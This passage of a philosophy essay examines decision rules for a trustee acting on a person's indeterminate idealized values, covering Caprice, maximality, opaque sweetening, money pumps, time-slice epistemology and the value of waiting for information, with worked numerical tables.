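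The difference matters because the trustee, unlike Alpha, isn't forced to take sides. Alpha can only invest or refuse, and each is wrong on one sharpening. The trustee can avoid a groundless judgement by splitting the money, unless a duty to do what is best for Ana forbids it. Such a duty seems demanding when nothing settles what would be best. A trustee could reasonably think that it then weakens, and that he should do something that would be good for Ana on every sharpening. Williams's model doesn't include this weaker duty, since its standard on each sharpening is whatever is best.

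### When it is indeterminate what to do

Caprice counts an option as permissible if it is permissible on some sharpening. Rinard (2015) argues in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* that this is a mistake. She treats a set of probability functions as supervaluationists treat a set of sharpenings, and applies their usual definitions to claims about what one may do.

- If an action is permissible on every function in the set, it is determinately permissible.
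- If it is impermissible on every function, it is determinately impermissible.
- If it is permissible on some and impermissible on others, it is indeterminate whether it is permissible.

If we apply this to Ana's idealizations, it is indeterminate whether the trustee may fund the reserve and whether he may fund the school. Splitting the money, tossing the coin and doing nothing are determinately impermissible.

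Rinard thinks philosophers overlooked this view because they assumed that an acceptable theory must classify every action as either permissible or impermissible. The trustee ought to do what is best for Ana, so if "best for Ana" is unsettled, "ought" is probably not fully settled either. Caprice seems to count an option as definitely permissible when the facts leave that unsettled.

Rinard's theory gives the trustee very little help. It gives him reason to avoid three options but no guidance on the remaining two, and he has to do something. Williams objects that this only restates the original problem. He agrees with Rinard about what the trustee objectively ought to do, but adds a separate sense of "permissible" for someone who needs advice. Someone persuaded by Rinard can ask whether this second sense really exists, or whether calling an act "permissible" in this sense just means that nobody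 can neutrally criticize it.

Bradley makes a different objection to her rule, and to rules from Sarah Moss and Rohan Sud, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*. People often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, and many philosophers adopt imprecise credences partly to make sense of this preference. Bradley argues that all three rules have difficulty justifying it over a series of choices. The objection matters more for someone who uses the rule to deal with missing evidence than for the trustee, who isn't betting on anything if Ana's values are unsettled.

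### The rules compared

The last column of this table shows what happens if the trustee must choose between Reserve and School-plus, with Nothing available only as the fallback for the first rule.

| Rule | Original four options | With the coin toss added | Reserve or School-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than Nothing on every sharpening | Split | Split or toss | Neither |
| Caprice | Reserve or School | Reserve or School | Either |
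| Maximality | Reserve, School or Split | Reserve, School or toss | Either |
| Best worst case | Split | Toss | School-plus |
| Levi's two steps, using only the two columns | Reserve or School | Reserve or School | School-plus |
| Expected value at even odds | Reserve or School | Reserve, School or toss | School-plus |
| Randomize | Reserve or School, at even chances | Reserve or School, at even chances | Either, at even chances |
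| Mind-making, if he must fund what she would most want | Reserve or School, whichever he judges she would want | Same | Either, on the same basis |
| Rinard | Indeterminate for Reserve and School, all others impermissible | Same | Indeterminate for both |

Maximality is nearly the only rule here that both allows a compromise and ignores the concert, and it no longer allows the compromise once a coin toss is an option. Levi's row would also change if we used convex sets, as he does. The toss, if available, would then tie with Reserve and School when the two columns have equal weight, so it would pass the first step, and the second step would select it because its worst case is 5.

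### What the uncertainty reading can accept

If one of Ana's extrapolations is correct and the trustee has an exact probability for each, the only one of these rules he needs is expected value. Split is better than Nothing whatever the probabilities are, but this gives him no reason to choose Split over a large gift. At even odds, he may pick Reserve or School at random or toss a coin, because all three have an expected value of 5.

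He should not use Randomize when the odds are uneven. If the probability of Idealization 1 is 0.6, funding the reserve with a chance of 0.6 and the school with a chance of 0.4 has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, which is less than the expected value of 6 from funding the reserve for certain.

If his credences are imprecise, he can use Caprice, maximality, the best worst case, Levi's two steps or Rinard's rule, but he applies them to the probabilities in his range instead of to the two columns. This can reverse the advice. Suppose Split is worth 8 and his probability for Idealization 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Reserve and School are then each worth at most 6, so all of these rules require him to split the money. On the indeterminacy reading, the rules apply only to the two columns, and Caprice and Rinard's rule forbid splitting it.

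New evidence also affects only the uncertain trustee, because it can change his range of probabilities but not the columns themselves. Maximality permits Split at its original value of 4 if his range is 0.3 to 0.7, because Reserve is worth only 3 at one end and School only 3 at the other. If he finds letters that narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, both large gifts are worth at least 4.5 throughout, and he may no longer split the money.

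Mind-making doesn't suit the uncertainty reading. If there is a fact about what Ana would have wanted, and the trustee simply decides to believe she would have wanted the reserve, a neutral observer can object that his evidence doesn't support so much confidence. She can also object to his choice, because if Split is worth 8 and the evidence is evenly balanced, he has given up a certain 8 for an even chance of 10 or 0.

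## Choices that involve chance and choices made in sequence

So far the trustee has known which gift he was making and has chosen only once. The rules have stranger implications when an option's outcome depends on chance or when one choice follows another.

### Two doors

Suppose the reserve and the school have offices in the same building, and a fair coin has decided which is behind the left door and which is behind the right. The trustee can't find out how the coin landed, and he has to leave all of Ana's money at one door. A local firm will add a small extra, worth 1 on both idealizations, to any gift left at the left door. The brackets give each gift's value on Idealization 1 and then on Idealization 2.

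| Coin | Left door | Right door | Better on Idealization 1 | Better on Idealization 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Reserve-plus (11, 1) | School (0, 10) | Left | Right |
| Tails | School-plus (1, 11) | Reserve (10, 0) | Right | Left |

On Idealization 1, the left door is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 on average, and the right door is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Idealization 2 gives the same averages. Caprice, maximality and Rinard's rule all require choosing the left door, since every sharpening favours it.

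But if the doors were open, the trustee could choose either gift. After heads he would be choosing between Reserve-plus and School, and after tails between School-plus and Reserve. In each pair, neither gift is better on both idealizations. So even an extra worth a hundredth of a point settles the choice when the doors are shut, though it wouldn't if they were open.

This depends on the coin being nearly fair. If the chance that the reserve is on the left is 0.6, the left door scores 7 against the right door's 4 on Idealization 1, but 5 against 6 on Idealization 2, and the trustee may choose either. With an extra worth 1, the left door is better on both idealizations only when that chance is between 0.45 and 0.55.

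Philosophers call such cases *opaque sweetening*. Hare (2010) raised the problem in *Take the sugar*, and the debate has centred on two answers. On *prospectism*, you may choose an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one of the value functions that represent your preferences. This is Caprice applied to gambles, and it requires you to choose the left door. On *deferentialism*, you may defer to your better-informed self. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains this with a rescue example. You know that you would have no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half hours. If you can't tell which person is in which situation, a deferentialist says you may still have no preference.

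Because an idealized Ana is her better-informed self, idealizing her might seem to support deferentialism, but that depends on whether "if she knew more" includes how the coin landed. If it does, nothing settles which door she would want. If it covers only the facts about the land and the lessons, both idealized Anas, facing the closed doors, would leave the money on the left.

### Schoenfield's argument

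Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends the freedom to choose either door. In her example, you can fund either 50 extra meals a day for homeless people or an arts programme in a low-income school, and the two gifts are on a par. You have to deliver the money in cash, and one office is to the east and the other to the west, but you don't remember which is which. Then you see a man heading east on a hot day with a heavy suitcase, and you could give him a lift if you drove that way.

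Take any one of the value functions, and suppose that it gives the meals a value of *x* and the arts programme a value of *y*. Suppose the lift would add *r* to the first and *s* to the second, both positive. Then

EV(east) = 0.5(*x* + *r*) + 0.5(*y* + *s*) and EV(west) = 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*.

Driving east has the higher expected value whatever the numbers are. *Unanimity* is the principle that you ought to choose an option if it has the higher expected value on every function, so it implies that you ought to drive east. Schoenfield notes that every rule endorsed at the time for imprecise values or imprecise credences satisfies this principle.

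She rejects it because it conflicts with a principle she calls LINK. If you are certain that one option will bring about more value than the other, LINK requires you to choose it. If you are certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, LINK doesn't require you to choose either. The gifts are on a par, and adding a lift to the station to one of them doesn't make it better than the other. You can therefore be certain that neither direction will lead to a better result, so you may drive west.

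Schoenfield defends LINK by arguing that someone who cares about results uses expected value only because she doesn't know what the results will be. If she is certain that neither option will turn out better, maximizing expected value does nothing for what she cares about. Schoenfield compares this to a doctor recommending spinach over kale when everyone knows that neither is healthier.

Many people still think that you should help the man with the suitcase. Schoenfield answers that intuitions about the case differ, and that driving west might show bad character without being wrong. She also thinks that in most such cases one of the unknown results might be better than the other, or exactly as good. We should take the extra benefit in those cases, and we may be applying the same habit to this one.

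Hare also argues that you have most reason to go east. Every reason you have to go west is also a reason to go east, because either way you have the same chance of helping each programme, and you have one further reason to go east. Schoenfield replies that this depends on how we count reasons, because "I would help whichever programme is in the west" is a reason to go west but not to go east. She also says that reasons don't always simply add together. Jonathan Dancy describes cases where gaining a new reason for an action weakens the reasons you already had for it.

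The reply about counting doesn't help Ana's trustee much, since he has no interest in helping whichever organization happens to be on the right. His case for choosing the right door has to rest on LINK.

Schoenfield's argument assumes that the gifts are on a par, so it applies most directly to the gap reading. She suspects that it would also work if it were indeterminate which gift was better. She asks how it can be determinately true that you must choose one option over the other if you know that their relative value is indeterminate.

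On the indeterminacy reading, the trustee can accept both LINK and unanimity. LINK leaves him free to choose either door only if he is certain that neither leads to a better gift, but he is certain that one of them does, because on each sharpening one of the two gifts is better than the other. Schoenfield would need a stronger principle, one that leaves the trustee free whenever he is certain that neither gift is *determinately* better. But a determinate claim can have indeterminate parts, as "Patch 3 is red or it isn't" does, so the left door can determinately be the better bet even though it is indeterminate which gift is better. The trustee can also explain what he gains by choosing the left door, since both doors give an even chance of whichever gift Ana would prefer, and the left door adds 1.

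The verdict is the same on the uncertainty reading, because the trustee then thinks one gift is better but doesn't know which door it is behind. The dispute matters most for the gap reading. If "better for Ana" means "better on both idealizations", it is natural to treat gambles the same way, and both idealized Anas would choose the left door. LINK is more persuasive if a single idealized Ana determinately ranks neither gift above the other.

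### Results that are never worse

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) defend a related principle called Competitiveness. Roughly, you may choose an option if you know that its result will be no worse than that of any alternative. Ryan Doody has also defended deferentialism in several papers.

Their side has a stronger case if we replace the coin with three equally likely tickets.

| Ticket | Left door | Right door |
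|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve-plus (11, 1) | School (0, 10) |
| 2 | School-plus (1, 11) | Reserve (10, 0) |
| 3 | Reserve (10, 0) | Reserve-plus (11, 1) |

The left door averages about 7.3 on Idealization 1 and 4 on Idealization 2, while the right door averages 7 and about 3.7, so prospectism requires choosing the left door. Yet the gift on the left is never determinately better than the gift on the right, and it is determinately worse if ticket 3 comes up.

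The argument that the right door is better relies on the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in some case and worse in none. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden examines a similar principle about people, on which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. When some things are on a par, this principle produces circular rankings, and the principle about options does the same with tickets.

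| Ticket | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve-plus | Reserve | School |
| 2 | School | Reserve-plus | Reserve |
| 3 | Reserve | School | Reserve-plus |

X is better than Y if ticket 1 comes up, and the two are unranked otherwise, so the principle implies that X is better than Y. By the same reasoning, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X. Hedden concludes that the principle is false and that several influential arguments that depend on it fail, including some about parity under uncertainty. Competitiveness produces no such circle because it never ranks the options. It gives only a sufficient condition for an option to be permissible, and none of these three meets it, since each is worse than one of the others on some ticket.

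A more direct objection to deferentialism is that it conflicts with *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible result, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some result it gives a higher chance. In the original case, the left door gives even chances of Reserve-plus and School-plus, and the right door gives even chances of Reserve and School. The left door dominates because Reserve-plus is better than Reserve and School-plus is better than School. It also dominates in the three-ticket case. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) credit Ralf Bader with emphasizing this conflict and describe stochastic dominance as one of the most widely accepted principles in decision theory.

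In effect, the principle compares the left door after heads with the right door after tails. Deferentialists can object that the trustee will never be offered both gifts together, and that he should compare only what he could actually get. But Ana would value a gift to the reserve equally in either case, so her values give him no reason to care whether it follows heads or tails.

### Two clients

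Tarsney and colleagues use a weaker principle that is compatible with stochastic dominance. *Negative Dominance* says that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible results is at least as good as some possible result of the other. It does not apply to the two doors, because the left door may lead to Reserve-plus, which is better than the Reserve that may be behind the right door.

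The paper's example concerns two people's careers. A similar case arises if the trustee also acts for Ana's sister Bea. Bea has the same two admissible idealizations as Ana, each sister cares only about the gift made in her own name, and a coin toss will determine which gifts he makes.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reserve for Ana, School for Bea | School for Ana, Reserve for Bea |
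| B | Reserve-plus for Ana, Reserve for Bea | School for both |

Plan B seems better. Bea's chances are the same under both plans, and so are Ana's, except that under Plan B her gift to the reserve comes with an extra. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this judgement *Personal Good*. But suppose we add the sisters' values together.

| Correct idealizations | A, heads | A, tails | B, heads | B, tails |
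|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 10 | 10 | 21 | 0 |
| 1 for Ana, 2 for Bea | 20 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 for Ana, 1 for Bea | 0 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 for both | 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

Neither result of Plan B is higher than either result of Plan A in every row. If "better" means "higher in every row", Negative Dominance implies that Plan B is not better than Plan A, which contradicts Personal Good.

Tarsney and colleagues conclude that, given some modest assumptions, nobody can accept both Negative Dominance and Personal Good and also believe in incomparability. They extend the argument to views on which adding a person to the world makes it incomparable with the world as it was. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) had already shown a conflict between Negative Dominance and principles much stronger than Personal Good. Some egalitarians will reject Personal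 Good because it ignores how equal people end up being. Tarsney and colleagues think believers in incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, especially if they understand incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. Deferentialists can't give up Negative Dominance, because their own principle implies it.

The table shows why the move is easy on the indeterminacy reading. In every row, Plan B averages 10.5 and Plan A averages 10. In each row, some result of Plan B is better than some result of Plan A, although the pair is not the same in every row. So it is determinately true that some result of Plan B is better than some result of Plan A. The supervaluationist can keep Negative Dominance as a principle about what is better and give it up only as a principle about what is determinately better.

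### Partly uncertain, partly unsettled

The trustee may also be unsure which reading is right. Suppose he assigns probability *q* to Idealization 1 alone being correct and 1 − *q* to its being indeterminate which of the two is correct.

On the first sharpening, Idealization 1 is correct whichever possibility holds, so Reserve is worth 10 and School is worth 0. On the second sharpening, Idealization 1 is correct if the first possibility holds and Idealization 2 is correct otherwise, so Reserve is worth 10*q* on average and School is worth 10(1 − *q*).

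| Option | First sharpening | Second sharpening | Second sharpening if *q* = 0.3 | Second sharpening if *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10 | 10*q* | 3 | 6 |
| School | 0 | 10(1 − *q*) | 7 | 4 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If *q* is below one half, Caprice lets him fund either the reserve or the school. If *q* is above one half, both sharpenings favour the reserve and Caprice requires him to fund it, even if he still thinks there is a 49% chance that nothing settles the matter. So Ana's letters can be worth reading even if they never make him sure.

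Mixing the readings also affects compromises. If Split were worth 8, it would be best on the second sharpening whenever *q* was between 0.2 and 0.8. Caprice would then permit Reserve and Split but forbid School. Caprice forbids splitting the money when the matter is certainly indeterminate, but here it would permit splitting given about a 20% chance that Idealization 1 is simply correct.

Now suppose he gives probability *m* to the matter being indeterminate and thinks each idealization is otherwise equally likely to be the only correct one. Reserve is worth 5 + 5*m* on the first sharpening and School 5 − 5*m*, and on the second these values are reversed. A bonus for the school settles the choice if it is larger than 10*m*. If *m* is 1, the bonus has to exceed 10, and if *m* is 0, any bonus will do. If *m* is 0.05, a summer concert worth 1 is enough. So the size of the bonus needed to settle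 the choice shows how probable he thinks indeterminacy is.

Williams combines the two in a similar way for Alpha. Suppose she is only half confident that she will enter the cabinet, and that otherwise it was all a bad dream. Then her confidence that she will survive should be 1 on one sharpening and 0.5 on the other.

But his account of her choices assumes that all the imprecision in her state of mind comes from indeterminacy. A trustee whose evidence supports only a range for *q* has imprecision from two sources and needs a theory that combines them. That theory can't put everything into one set, because Levi's convexity requirement suits credences but, in Williams's view, not sharpenings. It would have to distinguish the differences that come from the evidence from those that come from indeterminacy.

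### Swapping twice

The second difficulty arises even without chance. Suppose the trustee has arranged to make the gift Reserve-plus. The school's director asks him to switch to School, and he agrees. Later, after the firm has withdrawn its extra, the reserve asks him to switch back, and he agrees again.

| Stage | Gift | Idealization 1 | Idealization 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Reserve-plus | 11 | 1 |
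| After the first swap | School | 0 | 10 |
| After the second swap | Reserve | 10 | 0 |

Caprice permits the first swap because School is better on Idealization 2, and the second because Reserve is better on Idealization 1. But the final gift is 1 point worse than the original on both idealizations.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. The best-known money pumps exploit circular preferences. Arbital's pizza eater, for example, would pay a little for each swap and end up with the slice she started with. Her preferences require every trade, but Caprice only permits the trustee's trades, so the objection to Caprice is weaker. Peterson (2015) raises this weaker objection to Hare's rule in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*.

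A trustee with an exact probability *p* for Idealization 1 will never make both swaps. The first swap requires School's value, 10(1 − *p*), to be at least Reserve-plus's value, 1 + 10*p*, so *p* can be at most 0.45. The second swap requires *p* to be at least 0.5.

Adam Elga used a similar problem in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) to argue against imprecise credences. In his example, someone offers you two bets on a claim, *H*, one after the other.

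| Bet | If *H* is true | If *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

If you accept both bets, you win $5 whatever happens, so it seems irrational to reject both. But suppose your credence in *H* ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A has a negative expected value if the probability of *H* is above 0.6, and Bet B does if it is below 0.4, so you may reject each bet when you consider it separately. The same is true if *H* is the indeterminate claim that Ana would prefer the reserve, because Bet A loses on one sharpening and Bet B loses on the other.

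Williams adapts the problem to Alpha's investment. Suppose that after Alpha has given up her party to invest, the broker offers to cancel the contract and return half her money, which would pay for a mediocre party worth 5 instead of the original party worth 10.

| Course of action | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the investment | 10 | −90 |
| Invest and refuse the buyback | 100 | −100 |
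| Invest and accept the buyback | 5 | −95 |

Caprice allows her to invest, because investing is best if she is Omega. It then allows her to accept the buyback, because −95 is better than −100 if she is not Omega. But if she does both, she ends up 5 points worse off on each sharpening than if she had rejected the investment. If she followed Randomize and made each choice independently with even chances, she would do both a quarter of the time.

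On the indeterminacy reading, the trustee determinately made exactly one mistake in his two swaps, though nothing settles which swap it was. The first was a mistake on Idealization 1 and the second on Idealization 2. On the gap reading, neither swap was a mistake in itself, because neither exchanged a gift for a worse one, but the combination was bad. In her second argument for separating hard cases from vague ones, Chang claims that vagueness prohibits what she calls "normative leakage" over a series of choices.

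### Judging whole plans

Weatherson's version of Caprice applies to whole sequences of choices, so a sequence is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Keeping Reserve-plus is best on Idealization 1, and swapping once is best on Idealization 2. Swapping twice is best on neither, so the trustee may not do it. The same rule forbids Alpha to invest and then accept the buyback.

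Permitting each of two acts but not both is not contradictory. Williams points out that you may be in a relationship with one person, or with another, but usually not with both at once. He still finds it strange in this case, because the first act is already over when the second is judged. It isn't clear whether Alpha acts permissibly when she accepts the buyback, or impermissibly because she has already invested.

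His main objection is that people don't choose whole plans. Nobody knows in advance which offers will come, so a complete plan would have to cover every possible offer. He says he can no more commit himself to such a plan now than he can hit a bullseye with a dart from twenty metres.

### Ruling out sharpenings

Williams therefore suggests keeping a list of the sharpenings not yet ruled out. Each time someone acts, she crosses off any sharpening on which the act was impermissible, and then acts only on those that remain. When the trustee swaps Reserve-plus for School, he crosses off Idealization 1, so he has to refuse the second swap. Alpha, having invested, has to refuse the buyback, and neither needs to plan for offers that may never come.

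Williams also tests this method on vague words. Suppose there are 99 borderline patches between clear red and clear orange, so the line could fall in 100 places. You are asked about each patch in order. You call the first one red with a chance of 99 in 100, and if you do, you rule out the one place for the line that would make it not red. If you have called the first 90 red, the chance that you will call the 91st red is still 9 in 10, which would explain why people in such a series feel pressure to say "red" once more. But the chance of calling the first 90 red is only 1 in 10, so overall you call the 91st red 9% of the time, just as you would if you saw it on its own. Williams grants that the prediction may be too strong towards the end. People who finally call a patch "not red" also sometimes go back and reclassify the last few, which his model doesn't explain.

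The list also gives the trustee a reason to choose for himself instead of tossing a coin. If he chooses the school himself, he crosses off Idealization 1. If he tosses a coin between Reserve-plus and School and the coin lands on School, he hasn't taken a side, so both idealizations stay on the list. He may then swap School for plain Reserve and lose a point.

Elga objects that a similar rule for credences changes a person's opinions when she has gained no evidence. One reply is that the list only records how Alpha has decided to act, and does not change her view about whether she is Omega.

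### Making up one's mind

The other reply is that Alpha's opinion does change, as in mind-making, and that she has evidence for the change. She knows that she invested, and if she assumes that she acts rationally, she can rule out every sharpening on which investing was irrational.

This would be a terrible argument if there were a fact about whether she is Omega. A trustee who reasoned "I funded the school and I act rationally, so Ana would have preferred the school" would be treating his own decision as evidence about her. On the indeterminacy reading, the argument is still groundless, as Williams accepts, but there is no fact for the trustee to get wrong.

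He turned to mind-making partly because of another puzzle from Elga. Suppose Alpha may invest now, reject the investment now, or take a few dollars, worth 1, to put the decision off for five minutes. Delay seems obviously best, since she will have the same two options and a little more money, but Caprice forbids it if she expects to choose at random later. If she is Omega, delay is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, while investing now is worth 100. If she isn't, delay is worth −94, while rejecting now is worth −90. Delay is therefore best on neither sharpening.

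Alpha could reply that she will decide now what to do in five minutes. "Delay, then invest" is worth 101 if she is Omega, and "delay, then reject" is worth −89 if she isn't, so the best option on each sharpening involves delay. Williams is sympathetic to this reply but doesn't think it covers every case. Delay might give her only a chance of a much better offer, and that chance might depend on something as remote as a vote in the United Nations, which few people plan for.

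If Alpha is certain she will act rationally, she doesn't need a plan. On the sharpening where she is Omega, acting rationally means investing, so she is certain she will invest later, and delay is worth 101. On the other sharpening she is certain she will reject, and delay is worth −89. Delay is now best on both. The problem is that she knows there is a 50% chance she will invest, yet she isn't 50% confident of it on either sharpening.

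### Whether past choices should bind

Moss (2015) objects to Williams's theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*. She defends *time-slice epistemology*, the view that rationality has no essentially diachronic norms, meaning norms that govern how a person's states at different times fit together. On this view, what it is rational for the trustee to do today doesn't depend on what he did last week.

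Suppose the trustee swaps Reserve-plus for School, then falls ill and is replaced. The reserve asks for the money back. Caprice lets the new trustee agree, because she has never acted on either idealization. The list would require the old trustee to refuse, although he would face the same choice with the same information about Ana. It is hard to see why his past should matter, especially when he had no grounds for his first decision.

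Moss supports her view by comparing indeterminacy with conflicts of value. She thinks our theories of people torn between incommensurable values should guide what we think about people torn between interpretations of a decision. Someone who gave to a nature charity last year isn't irrational if she gives to a music school this year, even though she can't rank the two.

A defender of mind-making can say that the old trustee differs from the new one today because he believes that Ana would prefer the school, so he would act against his own belief if he swapped back. But he adopted that belief without evidence and could drop it just as easily. Only a norm about sticking to past judgements would stop him, and a time-slice theorist denies that such norms exist.

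Time-slice theorists can let the trustee look ahead, however. Suppose that before the first swap he gives probability *x* to later swapping School for plain Reserve. The first swap is then worth 10*x* on Idealization 1, which is always less than Reserve-plus's 11. On Idealization 2 it is worth 10(1 − *x*), which is more than Reserve-plus's 1 only if *x* is below 0.9. So if he is at least 90% sure that he would swap again, Caprice no longer permits the first swap. This protects him from a loss he can clearly foresee, but at even odds Caprice still permits the first swap, which gives him a 50% chance of losing a point.

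A weaker commitment than mind-making would protect him fully. He could refuse any gift that is worse on every sharpening than one he has already turned down, as long as he has some alternative. After the first swap, he would then refuse plain Reserve, so nobody could exploit him in this way merely because Reserve and School are unranked. This policy leaves him freer than mind-making does. If the firm came back with a larger extra and the reserve offered a gift worth 12 and 2, he could accept it, but a trustee who had made up his mind in favour of the school would have to refuse.

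Even this policy makes his present options depend on his past ones. He can no longer choose reserve-plus, and if Moss is right, the fact that it was once offered gives him no reason to take it into account.

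## Waiting, asking and deciding for someone else

Alpha, choosing before she enters the cabinet, has to settle a question about herself, but the trustee's question is about Ana, who may be able to settle it for him. Suppose Ana is travelling and out of reach for a year. She has never thought about the choice between the reserve and the school, but when she returns she could think about it and tell him what she wants. He can give the money now or wait.

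Williams defends a groundless judgement by arguing that nobody neutral can criticize it. That works well enough for Alpha. But if the trustee funds the school, and Ana comes home, thinks it over and wants the reserve, the money is hers, so it would be odd to dismiss her complaint because she isn't neutral.

### What a year could teach the trustee

On the uncertainty reading, either large gift has an expected value of 5 at equal credence. If the year will reveal which idealization is correct, he can wait and then make the gift that is worth 10. Suppose the delay lowers the value by 1 on both idealizations, because the land deteriorates a little and the school takes its new pupils a year late. Waiting is then worth 9, so he should wait. The same holds for any loss below 5. If Split were worth 8, waiting with a loss of 1 would still be better, but only by 1.

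This is an instance of a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, which Neth (2025) sets out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Let *E* range over the things the trustee might find out, exactly one of which he will. Then

Σ *p*(*E*) × (highest expected value given *E*) ≥ highest expected value now.

For Ana, the left side is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 and the right side is 5. Weaker evidence is worth less. If her letters point to the correct idealization with probability 0.7, following them has an expected value of 7, so he should give up as much as 2 to read them.

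The theorem assumes that learning is free and changes neither the options nor their values. It also assumes that the learner maximizes expected value and is certain he will update his probabilities correctly. Neth argues that these assumptions are stronger than they look. Agents who have imprecise credences, or who think they might update badly, sometimes have reason to refuse free information. A trustee who suspects that one moving letter would sway him more than it should has such a reason to leave the box shut.

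### When there is nothing to learn

On the indeterminacy reading, the year gives Ana time to decide but reveals nothing about what she would have wanted. Suppose she is equally likely to choose either gift, and the trustee will do what she says. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4 on Idealization 1, and the same on Idealization 2.

| Option | Idealization 1 | Idealization 2 |
|---|---|---|
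| Reserve now | 10 | 0 |
| School now | 0 | 10 |
| Split now | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for Ana | 4 | 4 |

Caprice therefore forbids waiting, since it is best on neither idealization. The even chances don't matter much, because if Ana has a chance *c* of choosing the reserve, waiting is worth 10*c* − 1 on Idealization 1 and 10(1 − *c*) − 1 on Idealization 2, never more than 9 on either. Even without the loss from delay, waiting with even chances would be worth 5 on both, and Caprice would still forbid it.

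Maximality permits waiting if these are the only options. But a coin toss between the two gifts is worth 5 on both idealizations, so once the trustee has a coin, maximality forbids waiting too. He should toss the coin instead of asking Ana. Hardly anyone will believe this, so it is worth checking what the calculation assumes:

- A gift's value depends only on what the idealized Anas think of it, so it makes no difference whether Ana chose it herself.
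- Nothing that happens during the year rules out either idealization.
- The trustee's duty is to fund what Ana would most want if idealized, and her actual decision has no weight of its own.

The third assumption is the doubtful one, and there are several ways to replace it. The brackets in the table below give values on Idealization 1 and Idealization 2, in that order.

| How Ana's own decision counts | Reserve now | School now | Wait | Caprice on waiting |
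|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no weight of its own | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | Forbids it |
| Both idealized Anas value her deciding at 3 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (7, 7) | Forbids it |
| Both idealized Anas value her deciding at 7 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (11, 11) | Requires it |
| It makes the gift she chooses worth 10 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (9, 9) | Forbids it |
| She will decide anyway, and only a gift that matches her decision is worth 10 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (9, 9) | Requires it |

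If the idealized Anas care that Ana makes the choice herself, waiting gains whatever value they place on that. Under Caprice the gain has to reach 6, which is more than half the difference between the best gift and the worst. It isn't obvious that they would value her choosing that highly. The Ana who learned the facts first is convinced that the land matters most, and she might not want to leave the choice to a less informed Ana who could pick the school. But many people would rather make a worse choice themselves than have someone else make a better one for them.

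The last two rows give Ana's decision an authority that doesn't come from the idealizations. In the fourth row, this isn't enough for Caprice to require waiting, because giving to the reserve now is still worth 10 on Idealization 1 and waiting is worth only 9. In the last row, her decision is also the standard for gifts made before it. A gift made now has an even chance of matching her decision, so it is worth 5, while waiting is worth 9. These are the same figures as on the uncertainty reading, because there is now something to learn, namely what Ana will decide.

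The trustee may also be unsure which reading is right. Suppose again that he gives probability *m* to indeterminacy and splits the rest evenly between the idealizations, so that each large gift is worth 5 + 5*m* on one sharpening and 5 − 5*m* on the other. If the year will reveal the correct idealization when there is one, and her decision has no authority of its own, waiting is worth 9(1 − *m*) + 4*m* = 9 − 5*m* on each sharpening, which makes it best on both when *m* is below 0.4. So a trustee who is 70% confident that there is a fact about what Ana would have wanted has to wait, while one who is 50% confident has to act now.

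### Where her authority could come from

Chang's account of commitment would explain why it matters that Ana decides. Chang distinguishes *given* reasons, which a person finds in her situation, from reasons that a person creates by committing herself. Two careers may be on a par as far as the given reasons go. If someone then commits herself to one of them, as people do to a spouse or a cause, she gives herself a new reason to pursue it. Critics worry that this would let people create reasons for anything. Chang answers that a commitment creates reasons only when the given reasons don't settle the choice, so Ana couldn't create a reason to burn the money.

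On this account, the trustee can't commit for Ana. He can devote himself to the reserve, but that gives him, not Ana, a reason to support it, and he is spending her money. So on the gap reading there is a reason to wait, because Ana may commit to one of the gifts and then have more reason to want it. If she doesn't, she gets a slightly reduced version of one of two gifts, neither of which she ranked above the other.

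Chang's account fits the indeterminacy reading less well. On that reading, the given reasons haven't clearly run out, because they favour one of the gifts on each sharpening. But someone who thinks that people partly create their idealized values through the decisions they make while reflecting can reach a similar result without parity. Ana's thinking about the money would then help give her a settled view.

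Both accounts most naturally support the fourth row of the table, not the last. A commitment Ana makes next year gives her reasons from then on, so it doesn't show that a gift made now was the wrong one. To reach the last row, the trustee has to add that Ana will live with the result mostly after she has made up her mind, so her later view should count for more than the fact that her values are unsettled today. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't help if Ana has died or can no longer decide, since nobody else could make the commitment and there is nothing to wait for.

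### Yudkowsky's advice

Yudkowsky argues that people acting on a friend's extrapolated wishes should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that answer. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children. By this standard, the trustee may act for Ana only on matters where a short explanation would win her over, and neither large gift clearly qualifies.

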